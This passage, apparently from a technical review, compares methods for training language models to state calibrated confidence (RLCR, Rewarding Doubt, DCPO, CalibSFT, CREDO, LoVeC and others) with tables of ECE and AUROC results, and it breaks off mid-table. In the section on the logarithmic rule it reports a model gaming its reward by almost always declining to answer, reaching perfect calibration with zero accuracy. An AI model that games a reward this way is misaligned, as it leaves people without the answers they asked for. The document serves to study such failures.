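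### Why reward training might transfer better

Damani and colleagues offer three hypotheses for RLCR's advantage on new datasets:

- **Written reasoning.** The model discusses its uncertainty before it states a confidence, which may help it notice problems.
- **A moving target.** The model has to keep revising its confidence as its accuracy changes during training.
- **Shared representations.** The same model solves the problem and judges the solution, so its judgment can draw on whatever it computed while solving.

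The researchers directly tested only the effect of written reasoning. Instructing the trained RLCR model to skip its uncertainty analysis raised its average ECE on the new datasets from 0.21 to 0.26. In another test, they trained some classifiers on RLVR outputs and others on RLCR outputs with the confidence scores deleted. Classifiers with 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters did better with the RLCR outputs, but the choice of outputs made little difference at 7 billion parameters. The larger classifier could apparently find signs of error in the solution itself. This test used only HotpotQA questions with paragraphs missing, so it doesn't show whether the analysis helps a classifier on new subjects.

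A linear probe reads the solving model's own activations, yet it had the worst average ECE of the three predictors after HotpotQA training. Access to the model's representations therefore does not by itself ensure better calibration, although a model that can adjust those representations during training may use them better than a probe can.

The experiment in which Damani and colleagues trained only the text after an RLVR model's answers is more informative, because that model had written reasoning and shared representations, but the answers it learned to judge did not change during training. On the new datasets, it performed almost the same as the separate cross-entropy classifier, with an ECE of 0.25 compared with 0.24, an AUROC of 0.57 compared with 0.58, and a Brier score of 0.27 for both. This suggests that RLCR's advantage comes from learning to answer and to judge the answers at the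 same time.

Wang and colleagues later got a conflicting result. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with several confidence rewards and tested it on eight datasets from outside mathematics. One method, which followed *Rewarding Doubt*, trained only the confidence of a finished RLVR model, with no further training of its reasoning. It had an ECE of 0.240 and an AUROC of 0.699, compared with 0.312 and 0.694 for RLCR. The moving target can't be necessary for transfer if a model without one does at least as well. The result also counts against Damani and colleagues' suggestion that an RLVR model is a poor starting point. The two experiments used different base models and training subjects, and either difference could explain the conflict.

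Learning to answer and to judge those answers together is also not enough for calibration to carry over to new domains. The model that Damani and colleagues rewarded for declining to answer learned both at once, but on the new datasets its ECE was 0.35 and its AUROC was 0.59.

### A risk of the logarithmic rule

The logarithmic penalty transferred about as well as RLCR's squared error, but the two rules differ in one important way. Suppose the model states its true chance of being right, p. With a logarithmic penalty and a reward of 1 for correctness, its expected reward is

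p + p·ln(p) + (1 − p)·ln(1 − p).

At p = 0.5 this expected reward is about −0.19, which is worse than the 0 earned by a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0. An honest attempt earns more than that only when p is above about 0.65. With RLCR the expected reward for an honest attempt is p², so it is always at least as good as giving up.

Damani and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a guessing game. The model saw up to five random draws from five options with unknown probabilities and could either predict the next draw or reply −1 with a confidence of 0. With the logarithmic penalty, it learned to reply −1 almost every time, which gave it perfect calibration and an accuracy of zero. With the squared error, it kept guessing and reached an accuracy of 34% and an ECE of 0.02.

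No such collapse happened on HotpotQA, even though the trained models could answer fewer than half of the training-style questions. The incentive to give up is present, but models don't always learn to do so. Damani and colleagues think the outcome depends on the data and the size of the model.

### Supervised fine-tuning on confidence targets

A developer can also train the model to reproduce examples of good confidence statements. Choosing the confidence number for each example is difficult because nobody can observe an answer's true chance of being right.

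Wang and colleagues propose *CalibSFT*, in which the model first answers each training question 50 times. As in DCPO, each answer's confidence target is halfway between its correctness (1 or 0) and the share of the 50 answers that were right. On a question the model gets right 40% of the time, a right answer has a target of 0.7 and a wrong one 0.2. Because 61% of the raw targets are exactly 0 or 1, the method then selects equal numbers of examples for each target value. The model learns confidence from all the selected answers but reasoning only from the right ones, so that it doesn't copy mistakes.

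Wang and colleagues designed this to prepare the model for reinforcement learning, so that it already writes a wide range of confidence values when the rewards begin. They also prove a lower bound on the error that a narrow range adds. If an answer has a 0.3 chance of being right and the model never writes a value below 0.8, its expected squared error is at least 0.25 above the best possible.

They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and tested five confidence rewards with and without this preparation. The five were RLCR, *Rewarding Doubt*, DCPO, and two other methods that train answers and confidence together, CoCA and C3RL. The table gives averages over the eight datasets outside mathematics, which include HotpotQA, TriviaQA, PopQA and a set of reasoning puzzles.

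| Reinforcement learning | ECE without CalibSFT | ECE with CalibSFT | AUROC without CalibSFT | AUROC with CalibSFT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.469 | 0.255 | 0.657 | 0.612 |
| RLCR | 0.312 | 0.182 | 0.694 | 0.713 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 0.240 | 0.189 | 0.699 | 0.739 |
| CoCA | 0.241 | 0.189 | 0.668 | 0.712 |
| DCPO | 0.324 | 0.173 | 0.681 | 0.728 |
| C3RL | 0.480 | 0.174 | 0.622 | 0.630 |

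Fine-tuning alone nearly halved ECE on the new subjects, a larger reduction than RLCR achieved alone. After fine-tuning, the model was better at recognizing its mistakes in mathematics, where AUROC rose from 0.719 to 0.799, but worse at it on the new subjects, where AUROC fell from 0.657 to 0.612. RLCR improved AUROC on both mathematics and the new subjects.

The way fine-tuning uses its targets may explain part of the drop, though nobody has tested this. Wang and colleagues prove that the targets are right on average, meaning that a model graded on them by a proper scoring rule would do best to state its true accuracy on the question. But fine-tuning teaches the model to reproduce the target as text. If the model can't tell whether its answer to the 40% question is right, the ideal confidence is 0.4. A model that imitates the examples would instead write 0.7 some of the time and 0.2 the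 rest, at random. This randomness lowers AUROC, and it would occur more often on subjects where the model is worse at recognizing its errors.

Adding reinforcement learning after CalibSFT repaired the ranking and improved ECE further. With RLCR, AUROC rose from 0.612 to 0.713 and ECE fell from 0.255 to 0.182. The combined model's average accuracy was 67% on the mathematics tests and 46% on the others, so a constant confidence of 0.67 would have an ECE of at least 0.21 on the new subjects. The combination beats this baseline. RLCR alone did not convincingly beat such a baseline when Damani and colleagues used it to train a model on mathematics.

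Using CalibSFT before RLCR, rather than RLCR alone, also made average confidence follow difficulty somewhat better. Across the eight new datasets, the correlation between average confidence and accuracy rose from 0.51 to 0.73. Eight datasets are too few to measure a correlation precisely, but the correlation rose for all five rewards. CalibSFT before RLCR also improved ECE in a different model family, lowering a small Gemma 4 model's average on three new datasets from 0.28 to 0.16.

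The table also shows how DCPO transfers to new subjects, which its own tests did not cover. Without CalibSFT, DCPO transferred about as well as RLCR, so training the reasoning and the confidence on separate signals made little difference to transfer in this comparison.

### Few distinct values

Even after reward training, many models use only a few confidence values. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) measure this in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* by the number of effective levels, which is 1 divided by the sum of each value's squared share. A model that writes 0.9 half the time and 0.95 the other half has two effective levels. Qwen3-8B had fewer than ten, whether they trained it on correctness alone, with RLCR or with DCPO.

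After DCPO training on programming problems, the model gave its highest confidence value to about half of all answers. A user who wanted to accept only the most reliable fifth could not use the confidence values to choose among those answers.

Clustering seems to hide information that the model has. Fan and colleagues tried to recover it by using the probabilities of the digits the model could have written. If the model had a 0.6 probability of writing 0.9 and a 0.4 probability of writing 0.7, they used the weighted average, 0.82. This needs no further training. They tried it on models trained on programming and tested on mathematics, and vice versa.

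| Training method and test subject | ECE: written | ECE: digit average | AUROC: written | AUROC: digit average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RLCR, mathematics | 0.170 | 0.172 | 0.815 | 0.833 |
| RLCR, programming | 0.228 | 0.232 | 0.792 | 0.816 |
| DCPO, mathematics | 0.205 | 0.203 | 0.755 | 0.835 |
| DCPO, programming | 0.330 | 0.275 | 0.746 | 0.778 |

Ranking improved in all four cases, including on the subject the model had not trained on. ECE hardly changed in three of them, so the clustering mostly reduces discrimination. A model whose average confidence is too high is still overconfident when it expresses that confidence more finely.

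### Replacing the written number

The method that Fan and colleagues propose, CREDO, does away with the written number altogether. They add two special tokens to the model's vocabulary, one for high confidence and one for low. When the model reaches the place for its confidence, a program reads the probability of each token and computes

confidence = P(high) / (P(high) + P(low)).

Fan and colleagues call this a readout. It can take any value between 0 and 1, and it doesn't depend on which token the model samples. Sampling adds noise to a written confidence. If an answer has a 0.7 chance of being correct, a model that writes 0.6 and 0.8 equally often has the right average, but its expected squared error is 0.01 higher than if it always wrote 0.7.

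When the model writes its confidence as a number, the only training signal for that number is the reward it earned. The readout, however, is a smooth function of the model's weights, so training can compute how to change each weight to reduce the squared error, as with a classifier. Reinforcement learning still trains the answer and the uncertainty analysis, and gives extra weight to answers whose correctness was far from the stated confidence.

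CREDO uses the same kind of target as DCPO, but with squared error, so it avoids DCPO's incentive to overstate confidence. The target still pulls confidence toward the model's average accuracy on the question. If an answer has a 0.9 chance of being right on a question the model gets right half the time, the best readout under this target is about 0.73.

When trained on programming and tested on mathematics, CREDO had an ECE of 0.117, compared with 0.170 for RLCR and 0.205 for DCPO. Its Brier score was 0.142, compared with 0.186 for RLCR and 0.205 for DCPO. The ECE varied considerably between the three training runs, so the Brier score is stronger evidence. Fan and colleagues report that CREDO also has an advantage when trained on mathematics and tested on programming.

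The gains hold outside the training domain, but the change in domain tested was fairly narrow, because mathematics and programming both involve long chains of reasoning that a program can check. Fan and colleagues didn't test trivia, medicine or common sense, where the other methods had the most trouble. A readout also requires access to token probabilities, which users don't have if they see only the model's text.

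CREDO's advantage depends on both of its changes. In a single in-domain run on mathematics, it had an ECE of 0.094. ECE rose to 0.262 when Fan and colleagues kept the two tokens but trained them only through the reward, and to 0.251 when they kept the direct training but replaced the tokens with the digit average. Both results are worse than RLCR's 0.167.

Fan and colleagues tested a much simpler alternative, training a model on correctness alone and attaching a small separate predictor at the same position. On mathematics, the predictor had an ECE of 0.106 and an AUROC of 0.902, better than RLCR on both and only slightly worse than CREDO. They did not test it on the other subject, where the classifiers and probes in earlier experiments lost most of their value.

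## Reasoning about uncertainty before stating a confidence

An RLCR model outputs its reasoning, answer, uncertainty analysis and confidence, in that order. This is an invented output for the question "In what year did the Forth Bridge open?"

| Part | Text |
| --- | --- |
| Reasoning | The Forth Bridge is a Victorian railway bridge in Scotland. Construction took most of the 1880s, so it probably opened around 1890. |
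| Answer | 1890 |
| Uncertainty analysis | I inferred the date from the construction period and do not remember the opening itself. It could be a year or two out. |
| Confidence | 0.6 |

The model answers before writing the analysis, so the analysis can change its confidence but not its answer. Damani and colleagues add a reward for writing all four parts in this order. For HotpotQA, they also prompt the model to name specific points where it could be wrong, without trying to fix them.

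### Removing the analysis at test time

Damani and colleagues tested the RLCR and RLVR models trained on HotpotQA, each with and without an analysis, to separate the effect of the reward from that of the analysis. The token counts are average output lengths.

| Training | Analysis at test time | HotpotQA: ECE | HotpotQA: tokens | Other datasets: ECE | Other datasets: Brier score | Other datasets: tokens |
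| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RLCR | yes | 0.03 | 249 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 300 |
| RLCR | no | 0.09 | 113 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 179 |
| RLVR | yes | 0.34 | 224 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 221 |
| RLVR | no | 0.37 | 92 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 142 |

On the other datasets, the reward lowers ECE by 0.18 with the analysis and 0.20 without it. The analysis lowers ECE by only 0.05 for the RLCR model and 0.07 for the RLVR model. Asking for an analysis does little for a model whose training gave it no incentive to lower its confidence. With the analysis, the RLVR model was right 53% of the time, and if nearly all of its calibration error was overconfidence, its average confidence was still about 92%.

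The analysis adds 120 to 140 tokens to the RLCR model's output, which more than doubles its length on HotpotQA. Accuracy is about the same without it, so Damani and colleagues suggest leaving the analysis out when efficiency matters most. On new subjects, the shorter output doesn't seem worth it, because without the analysis the model does no better than if it always stated a confidence of 0.44, its accuracy on questions like those in training. Even on HotpotQA, the model's Brier score without the analysis is 0.23, barely below the 0.24 it would get by always stating its average accuracy there as its confidence.

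Removing the analysis at test time doesn't show how a model trained without it would perform. The RLCR model learned to state its confidence after writing an analysis, so a prompt that forbids the analysis is unfamiliar to it, and some of the lost calibration may come from that. A model trained without analyses might have learned to judge its answers without them. It might also have done worse than the RLCR model does without its analysis, if practice at writing analyses improved that model's judgment even when it skips them. The RLVR model had no practice at writing analyses, so it is at a disadvantage when prompted to write one.

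Damani and colleagues trained without any analysis in their guessing game with five options, where RLCR reached an ECE of 0.02. So the reward can produce good calibration without the analysis, at least in a very simple task with no change of domain.

### Whether the analysis informs the number

A model's written reasoning doesn't always affect what it writes next. A model that analyzes its uncertainty before stating a confidence might have given the same number without the analysis.

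Damani and colleagues' classifier test is only weak evidence against this. Classifiers with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did better when they read RLCR outputs than when they read RLVR outputs, which contain no analysis, but classifiers with 7 billion parameters did not. The RLCR model itself has 7 billion parameters, so it may be large enough to judge its solutions without an analysis. The outputs also differ outside the analysis. On the question about Jacques Sernas, for example, the RLCR model noted in its reasoning, before it answered, that the paragraphs didn't give his nationality, while the RLVR model wrote that he was American. The small classifiers could have learned from hedges in the reasoning and ignored the analysis.

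In another experiment, Damani and colleagues held the solution and answer fixed and sampled the analysis repeatedly. The confidences mostly varied little, and averaging them improved the Brier score only modestly. They interpret this as a sign that the model's confidence is consistent, but the same result would appear if confidence depended mostly on the question and the solution, and hardly at all on the analysis. Confidence varied noticeably more when they also sampled new solutions.

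The published examples show that an analysis can miss the actual mistake. In one mathematics problem, five friends watch films in various groupings, and the model has to count the different films. It answered 71 instead of 63 because it assumed that it had already subtracted the films shared by the smaller groups. The analysis covered a possible ambiguity in the problem's wording but not this step, and the model gave a confidence of 0.6. Analyses learned on mathematics generally stayed generic like this, and a longer prompt that asked for specific doubts did not help.

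A model can state a sensible confidence even when its analysis is false. When asked who won an oceanography award in 2018, the RLCR model gave a wrong name. It then wrote that the awarding society's website doesn't provide this information, which it had no way of checking, and that the person it had named was not well known in the field. It gave its answer a confidence of 0.25.

The *Rewarding Doubt* model kept a modest ability to rank its answers on new subjects without writing any analysis of its uncertainty, so such analysis can't be necessary for transfer, though it may help.

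### Editing the reasoning

A more direct test is to edit a model's reasoning and see whether its confidence changes. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) did this with R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which learned to write long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. They used GPT-4.1 to remove either the hedges or the detours from its reasoning, then had the model answer again from the edited text. In a separate test, they cut the passage in which the model assesses its own confidence. NonambigQA is a set of short factual questions with a single clear answer.

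| Text before the confidence | TriviaQA: ECE | TriviaQA: AUROC | NonambigQA: ECE | NonambigQA: AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full reasoning | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| No assessment of confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| No hedges, such as "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| No alternatives or backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| No reasoning | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

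Accuracy hardly changed across the first four rows, so the edits affected confidence much more than the answers. Removing the assessment of confidence made little difference. But when the alternatives that the model had considered and rejected were removed, the text led straight to the answer and the model became overconfident, with ECE about as bad as with no reasoning at all.

The rise in AUROC without hedges is odd. Yoon and colleagues attribute it to the model giving almost only two values on TriviaQA, 95% and 65%, but using fewer values doesn't usually improve ranking. GPT-4.1, which knows many of the answers, may have worded the right ones more firmly as it edited.

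In this experiment, the discussion of confidence mattered less than the analysis did for RLCR. The length of the reasoning may explain the difference. R1-Distill-Qwen explores alternatives at length before it answers, so its reasoning already includes most of the reasons to doubt the answer. Without an analysis, the RLCR model wrote only 113 tokens on HotpotQA, including the answer and confidence, which leaves little room to consider alternatives.

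### Reasoning models compared with ordinary ones

Yoon and colleagues also compared six reasoning models with their ordinary versions, all with about 32 billion parameters. None of this involved training with a confidence reward. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of six sets: the two above, and the mathematical and non-mathematical questions from each of two hard multiple-choice benchmarks. The model solved the question, assessed its confidence and chose one of ten levels from "almost no chance" to "almost certain".

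The reasoning model was better on all three measures (ECE, Brier score and AUROC) in 33 of the 36 comparisons. The published tables list identical figures throughout for two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, presumably because of a copying error. That puts six comparisons in doubt, but reasoning models were still better in 27 of the other 30.

Higher accuracy doesn't explain the result. On NonambigQA, the reasoning version of GLM-4 was less accurate than the ordinary one (57% vs. 64%), yet its ECE was lower (0.209 vs. 0.246) and its AUROC was higher (0.721 vs. 0.643).

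To see when the improvement happens, the researchers cut off each piece of reasoning at eleven points, from 0% to 100% of its length, and made the model answer immediately. The reasoning models' calibration improved steadily as they kept more of their reasoning, except on ECE for Qwen3. The ordinary models' calibration showed no clear trend or got worse.

Ordinary models could also learn the habit from examples. With three samples of R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning in its prompt, the ordinary GLM-4's ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029 and its AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796. ECE fell much less for two other models (from 0.135 to 0.091 and from 0.118 to 0.096).

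Reasoning did not solve the problem that average confidence barely changes when difficulty does. R1-Distill-Qwen's accuracy fell from 73% on TriviaQA to 49% on NonambigQA, but its average confidence fell only from 77% to 69%, assuming all its calibration error was overconfidence. It rarely gave a confidence below 55%.

### More reasoning within the same model

*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that models become even more overconfident with deeper reasoning, which seems to contradict Yoon and colleagues. Mei and Zhang's team ran o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two models from early 2025, at low, medium and high reasoning effort. The models answered questions from five benchmarks, including GPQA and SimpleQA, and stated their confidence from 0 to 100.

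On average, more reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration, but the results varied by benchmark. On GPQA, going from low to high reasoning effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered expected calibration error (ECE) by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose slightly, but ECE rose much more.

More reasoning could have produced both results by making the models more confident. If the errors were all overconfidence and the GPQA figures are percentage points, average confidence rose by about 5 points on GPQA and by slightly more than ECE did on SimpleQA. Calibration improved only on GPQA, where accuracy rose faster than confidence. Reasoning can help a model solve a physics problem more than it can help with an obscure fact the model never learned.

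Mei and colleagues also looked at questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort. ECE on these questions rose with effort, by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude. Accuracy on them is zero, so ECE equals the average confidence. A model that became more confident about everything, including its right answers, would show the same increase. The increase is good evidence that confidence rises with effort, at least for o3-mini, but it doesn't show that the model got worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

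The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to, because Yoon and colleagues mostly compared extended reasoning with little or none, while Mei and colleagues compared more reasoning with less. When Yoon and colleagues forced models to continue past their natural stopping point by appending "Wait,", calibration did not reliably improve. They conclude that the quality of reasoning matters more than its length, which fits their editing experiment.

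Mei and colleagues also tested something close to RLCR's uncertainty analysis. A fresh copy of the model read the first copy's reasoning and gave a new confidence in the same answer. Average ECE on three hard benchmarks rose slightly with a neutral prompt but fell with prompts to find flaws in the reasoning. The improvement came from o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, mostly on SimpleQA. Claude became more overconfident, and the share of its answers with a confidence between 0.90 and 0.95 nearly doubled. Since similar instructions moved the models in opposite directions, prompting is an unreliable way to get a useful analysis, which is an argument for training with a reward that depends on the resulting confidence.

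### When the answer token copies the conclusion

*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, a study by Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues from Amazon's AI laboratory, examined a different measure of confidence, the probability that the model gives to its decision token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option. This measure needs no extra text, but it is almost useless after the model has written out its reasoning.

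They sampled 64 outputs per question from Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The questions came from CommonsenseQA and from OpenAI Moderation, a set of messages to classify as safe or unsafe. Depending on the model and dataset, the decision token had a probability above 0.99 in between 95% and almost 100% of the outputs, whether the decision was right or wrong. RLVR can't correct this by favoring better-calibrated outputs, because the models hardly ever produce any. Wang and colleagues describe a similar obstacle for stated confidence.

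To find the cause, Yaldiz and colleagues replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning from another question in the same dataset that had led to a different option. The model switched to that option in 92% to 100% of cases, again with a probability close to 1. The decision token evidently just copies the conclusion of the text before it, even when that text is about a different question. Its probability no longer shows any uncertainty the model had about the original question.

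If a stated confidence depends on the preceding text in a similar way, an uncertainty analysis could help by putting doubts, rather than a firm conclusion, just before the number. Yoon and colleagues produced overconfidence by removing alternatives, which fits this idea, but neither group tested the idea on a model trained with a confidence reward.

Yaldiz and colleagues' remedy is to train the decision token separately. They apply a cross-entropy loss to that token and the ordinary RLVR signal to all the other tokens. The loss pushes the probability of a right decision toward 1 and, after a wrong decision, pushes the probabilities toward an even split among the options. An even split is the lowest sensible target for the chosen option, because a lower probability would make the model pick an option that its own reasoning had rejected.

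This target builds in some overconfidence. Suppose the model chooses among K options, each decision has a probability p of being right, and the model can't tell which decisions are right. The target for the chosen option then averages p + (1 − p)/K, which is the probability that minimizes the loss. With two options and p = 0.8, the model minimizes its loss by assigning a probability of 0.9 to a decision that is right 80% of the time.

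For each task, the researchers trained models on 500 examples and tested them on a second dataset. After training on CommonsenseQA, they tested on OpenBookQA (school science), and after training on OpenAI Moderation, they tested on XSTest (prompts that test for exaggerated caution). These results are for the datasets the models had not trained on.

| Qwen3 size | OpenBookQA ECE: RLVR | OpenBookQA ECE: remedy | XSTest ECE: RLVR | XSTest ECE: remedy | XSTest AUROC: RLVR | XSTest AUROC: remedy |
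| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.7B | 0.115 | 0.053 | 0.202 | 0.155 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| 4B | 0.067 | 0.019 | 0.122 | 0.089 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| 8B | 0.049 | 0.018 | 0.135 | 0.064 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

ECE fell in every case, and accuracy stayed close to RLVR's or rose slightly. The figures probably make both methods look somewhat better than they are, because the researchers used test-set performance to choose which version of each model to report.

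The low ECE on OpenBookQA is weak evidence of transfer. If the models' calibration errors on CommonsenseQA were all overconfidence, their average confidence there after the remedy was about 0.90, 0.92 and 0.93. Their accuracy on the easier OpenBookQA was 88%, 94% and 96%. Giving every OpenBookQA answer the model's average confidence from CommonsenseQA would therefore have produced an ECE between 0.01 and 0.03, about as good as the trained models' scores. When the researchers gave the new loss five times as much weight in the smallest model, ECE fell to 0.04 on CommonsenseQA but rose to 0.10 on OpenBookQA. Average confidence had apparently settled near 0.8 on both, which was too low for the easier questions.

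The AUROC results on XSTest are better evidence that something transferred. RLVR left the two smaller models barely able to separate right decisions from wrong ones, and the remedy raised their AUROC by 0.15 or more.

Supervised fine-tuning, which trained the models to give the decision without reasoning, also carried over well. Its ECE was between 0.04 and 0.05 on OpenBookQA and between 0.07 and 0.12 on XSTest. It was about 3 points less accurate than RLVR on average, so on these tasks written reasoning improved accuracy somewhat but made the decision token's probability a much worse predictor of whether the decision was right.

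Yaldiz and colleagues used labelled OpenAI Moderation examples to recalibrate the plain RLVR models with Platt scaling and with isotonic regression, which can fit any non-decreasing curve. On XSTest, each method gave a lower ECE than the remedy at two of the three model sizes. But neither method can do much to change how answers rank by confidence, so a developer who needs to identify doubtful decisions would still have reason to change the training.

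## Changes in answer format and reasoning length

In most of the experiments so far, the model wrote one short answer and then one confidence rating. In practice, it may have to rate its confidence in every item in a list, every sentence of a biography, or an answer it reached after several web searches. Its reasoning may also be much longer or shorter than it was in training.

### One answer or several

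*Rewarding Doubt* comes closest to testing the effect of answer format alone. Bani-Harouni and colleagues used QAMPARI, a dataset of questions with several correct answers each. They prompted the model to list every answer it knew, with a confidence from 0 to 10 after each one, and compared this with asking for a single answer.

| Model, tested on QAMPARI | One answer: ECE | One answer: AUROC | Several answers: ECE | Several answers: AUROC |
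| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 0.588 | 0.579 | 0.532 | 0.605 |
| Trained on single answers | 0.154 | 0.724 | 0.178 | 0.662 |
| Trained on several answers | – | – | 0.106 | 0.727 |

For the model trained on single answers, switching to lists raised ECE by only 0.024 but lowered AUROC by 0.062. On lists, it achieved about five sixths of the ECE improvement that training on lists brought, and slightly less than half of the AUROC improvement. It also did slightly better than a probe trained on the lists, which had an ECE of 0.212 and an AUROC of 0.648. The two formats aren't fully comparable, because a single answer is presumably the model's best one, while a list also includes weaker guesses.

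The new questions seem to have hurt calibration more than the new format did. The single-answer model appears to be the one trained on TriviaQA. Its ECE was 0.023 there and 0.154 on QAMPARI, where it still gave one answer per question. QAMPARI may simply be harder. If the untrained model's miscalibration on QAMPARI was all overconfidence, its ECE of 0.588 means it got at most 41% of the single answers right, compared with 63% on TriviaQA.

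A later version of the paper also gives an ECE of 0.082 for the model trained on several answers. That figure probably comes from a different training run, since the two versions report different numbers of training steps (32,000 and 24,000).

### From open questions to multiple choice

The same group's move from TriviaQA to MedQA is harder to interpret because it changes the subject, the format and the chance of a lucky guess all at once. Lucky guesses alone can make the scores much worse. For example, a model might be able to answer half the questions without guessing and identify exactly which half. On open questions, it would state a confidence of 1 for that half and 0 for the rest, so its ECE would be 0 and its AUROC would be 1.

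When the same questions come with four options, the model still gets half of them right without guessing. It guesses on the rest and gets a quarter of those right, so its accuracy rises to 62.5%. If it still states a confidence of 0 after each guess, its ECE is 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. Its AUROC falls to 0.9, because a fifth of its right answers are now guesses with the same confidence as its wrong answers. Stating 0.25 after each guess would bring its ECE back to 0 but leave its AUROC at 0.9.

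A model's AUROC can therefore fall on multiple-choice questions even if its confidence tracks its knowledge as well as before. The multiple-choice format may explain part of the drop from 0.86 on TriviaQA to 0.66 on MedQA. Asking the same medical questions with and without the options would show how much of the drop comes from the format.

### How the question about confidence is put

Bani-Harouni and colleagues kept their prompts neutral because they noticed giving the model a role, such as "expert", affected its stated confidence. If a single word in the prompt can change stated confidence, part of what a model learns from a confidence reward may depend on the prompt used in training.

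This makes many comparisons slightly unfair. In Damani and colleagues' tests, for example, only the RLCR models were asked for their confidence in a way they had been trained on. They would lose that advantage if a user asked "how sure are you?" in the middle of a conversation.

The scale could matter too. A model trained to write whole numbers from 0 to 10 might write 7 instead of 70 when a user wants a percentage. The prompts in *Rewarding Doubt* for open questions, multiple choice and lists differ in wording, but all use a scale from 0 to 10. Calibration carried over to lists despite the small change in wording, but this doesn't show whether it would carry over to a different scale.

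### Confidence for each sentence

A long answer usually mixes true and false statements, so one number for the whole text isn't much use. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVeC*, trained models to write a confidence from 0 to 10 after every sentence. The training questions came from WildHallu, a set of 7,919 people, places and other subjects taken from real conversations with chatbots. A checking model compares each sentence with reference documents and gives it a factuality score f between 0 and 1. For a stated confidence c, the reward is a rescaled version of

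f·ln(c) + (1 − f)·ln(1 − c),

averaged over the sentences. It is the logarithmic reward from *Rewarding Doubt*, extended to sentences that are partly true, and it is highest at c = f.

They also tried direct preference optimization. Each pair contained the same text twice, once with the checker's scores as the confidences and once with random wrong ones.

The table shows results for Llama 3 8B on WildHallu and on two datasets it was not trained on, Bios (biographies) and a long-answer version of PopQA. All the trained models rated the same fixed texts. Factuality is graded here rather than marked right or wrong, so the table gives a version of ECE for graded labels, and the rank correlation between confidence and factuality instead of AUROC. LUQ, an existing method that needs no training, samples several answers and checks how well they agree.

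| Method | WildHallu: ECE | WildHallu: correlation | Bios: ECE | Bios: correlation | PopQA: ECE | PopQA: correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 0.060 | 0.09 | 0.241 | 0.01 | 0.237 | 0.05 |
| LUQ | 0.215 | 0.57 | 0.295 | 0.64 | 0.232 | 0.63 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.152 | 0.51 | 0.258 | 0.56 | 0.259 | 0.53 |
| Confidence reward | 0.025 | 0.57 | 0.042 | 0.65 | 0.062 | 0.63 |
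| Preference pairs | 0.050 | 0.60 | 0.073 | 0.66 | 0.017 | 0.63 |

The untrained model's near-zero correlations suggest that its confidence was almost constant. If its average confidence was about the same on WildHallu and Bios, the increase in its ECE means that the Bios texts were about 18 points less factual. A model that always gave a confidence equal to the average factuality on WildHallu would then have had an ECE of about 0.18 on Bios. The model trained with the confidence reward had an ECE of 0.042, so its average confidence must have fallen along with factuality. The RLCR models trained on short questions mostly did not lower their confidence when accuracy fell.

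Supervised fine-tuning produced a decent ranking on the new datasets, but its ECE was no better than the untrained model's. Correlations were higher on Bios and PopQA than on WildHallu. LUQ shows the same pattern, so the difference isn't a sign of unusually good transfer.

The change of domain was fairly small, which may explain the good result. All three datasets ask for a factual description of a subject, and GPT-4o marked all the test answers. WildHallu also covers both famous and obscure subjects, so the model could learn during training how its accuracy varies with how well known the subject is. HotpotQA and Big-Math give less practice at this.

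Zhang and colleagues report that their models also transferred in the opposite direction, from long texts to single answers on TriviaQA, where their results came close to those of *Rewarding Doubt*, whose model was trained on that dataset. They also looked at which numbers each model was most likely to write after a sentence. After a true sentence, the model trained with the confidence reward ranked 10 first, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, while the fine-tuned model ranked 10 first, then 0, 1 and 4. These are single examples, but they suggest that the reward taught the model to treat the numbers as a scale, which might help if a user asked for a different scale.

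### Agents that search or run code

An agent is a model that works in several steps and can use tools. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of a search engine and a code interpreter on Qwen2.5-3B. They measured the model's average confidence on questions it got wrong under all three conditions below, so the ideal average is 0.

| Dataset and tool | No tool | Tool, prompt only | Tool, trained on correctness |
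| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Questions, search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA, search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| AIME 2024, code | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| MATH-500, code | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Using search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, while running code made it less confident in them. Xuan and colleagues suggest this is because faulty code often produces an error message, while a search engine nearly always returns something, whether or not it answers the question. This is plausible, but the experiment used search only on factual questions and code only on mathematics, so it can't separate the effect of the tool from that of the subject. Even with code, the model's average confidence in its wrong answers was close to 0.9.

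They then trained search agents on Natural Questions and HotpotQA with several confidence rewards, using an offline copy of Wikipedia. MSCR is the reward they propose. To test transfer, they used SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up set of 1,000 questions from SimpleQA.

| Base model and reward | Natural Questions: accuracy | Natural Questions: ECE | SimpleQA Verified: accuracy | SimpleQA Verified: ECE | SimpleQA Verified: AUROC |
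| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B, correctness only | 43.1% | 0.528 | 34.8% | 0.610 | 0.702 |
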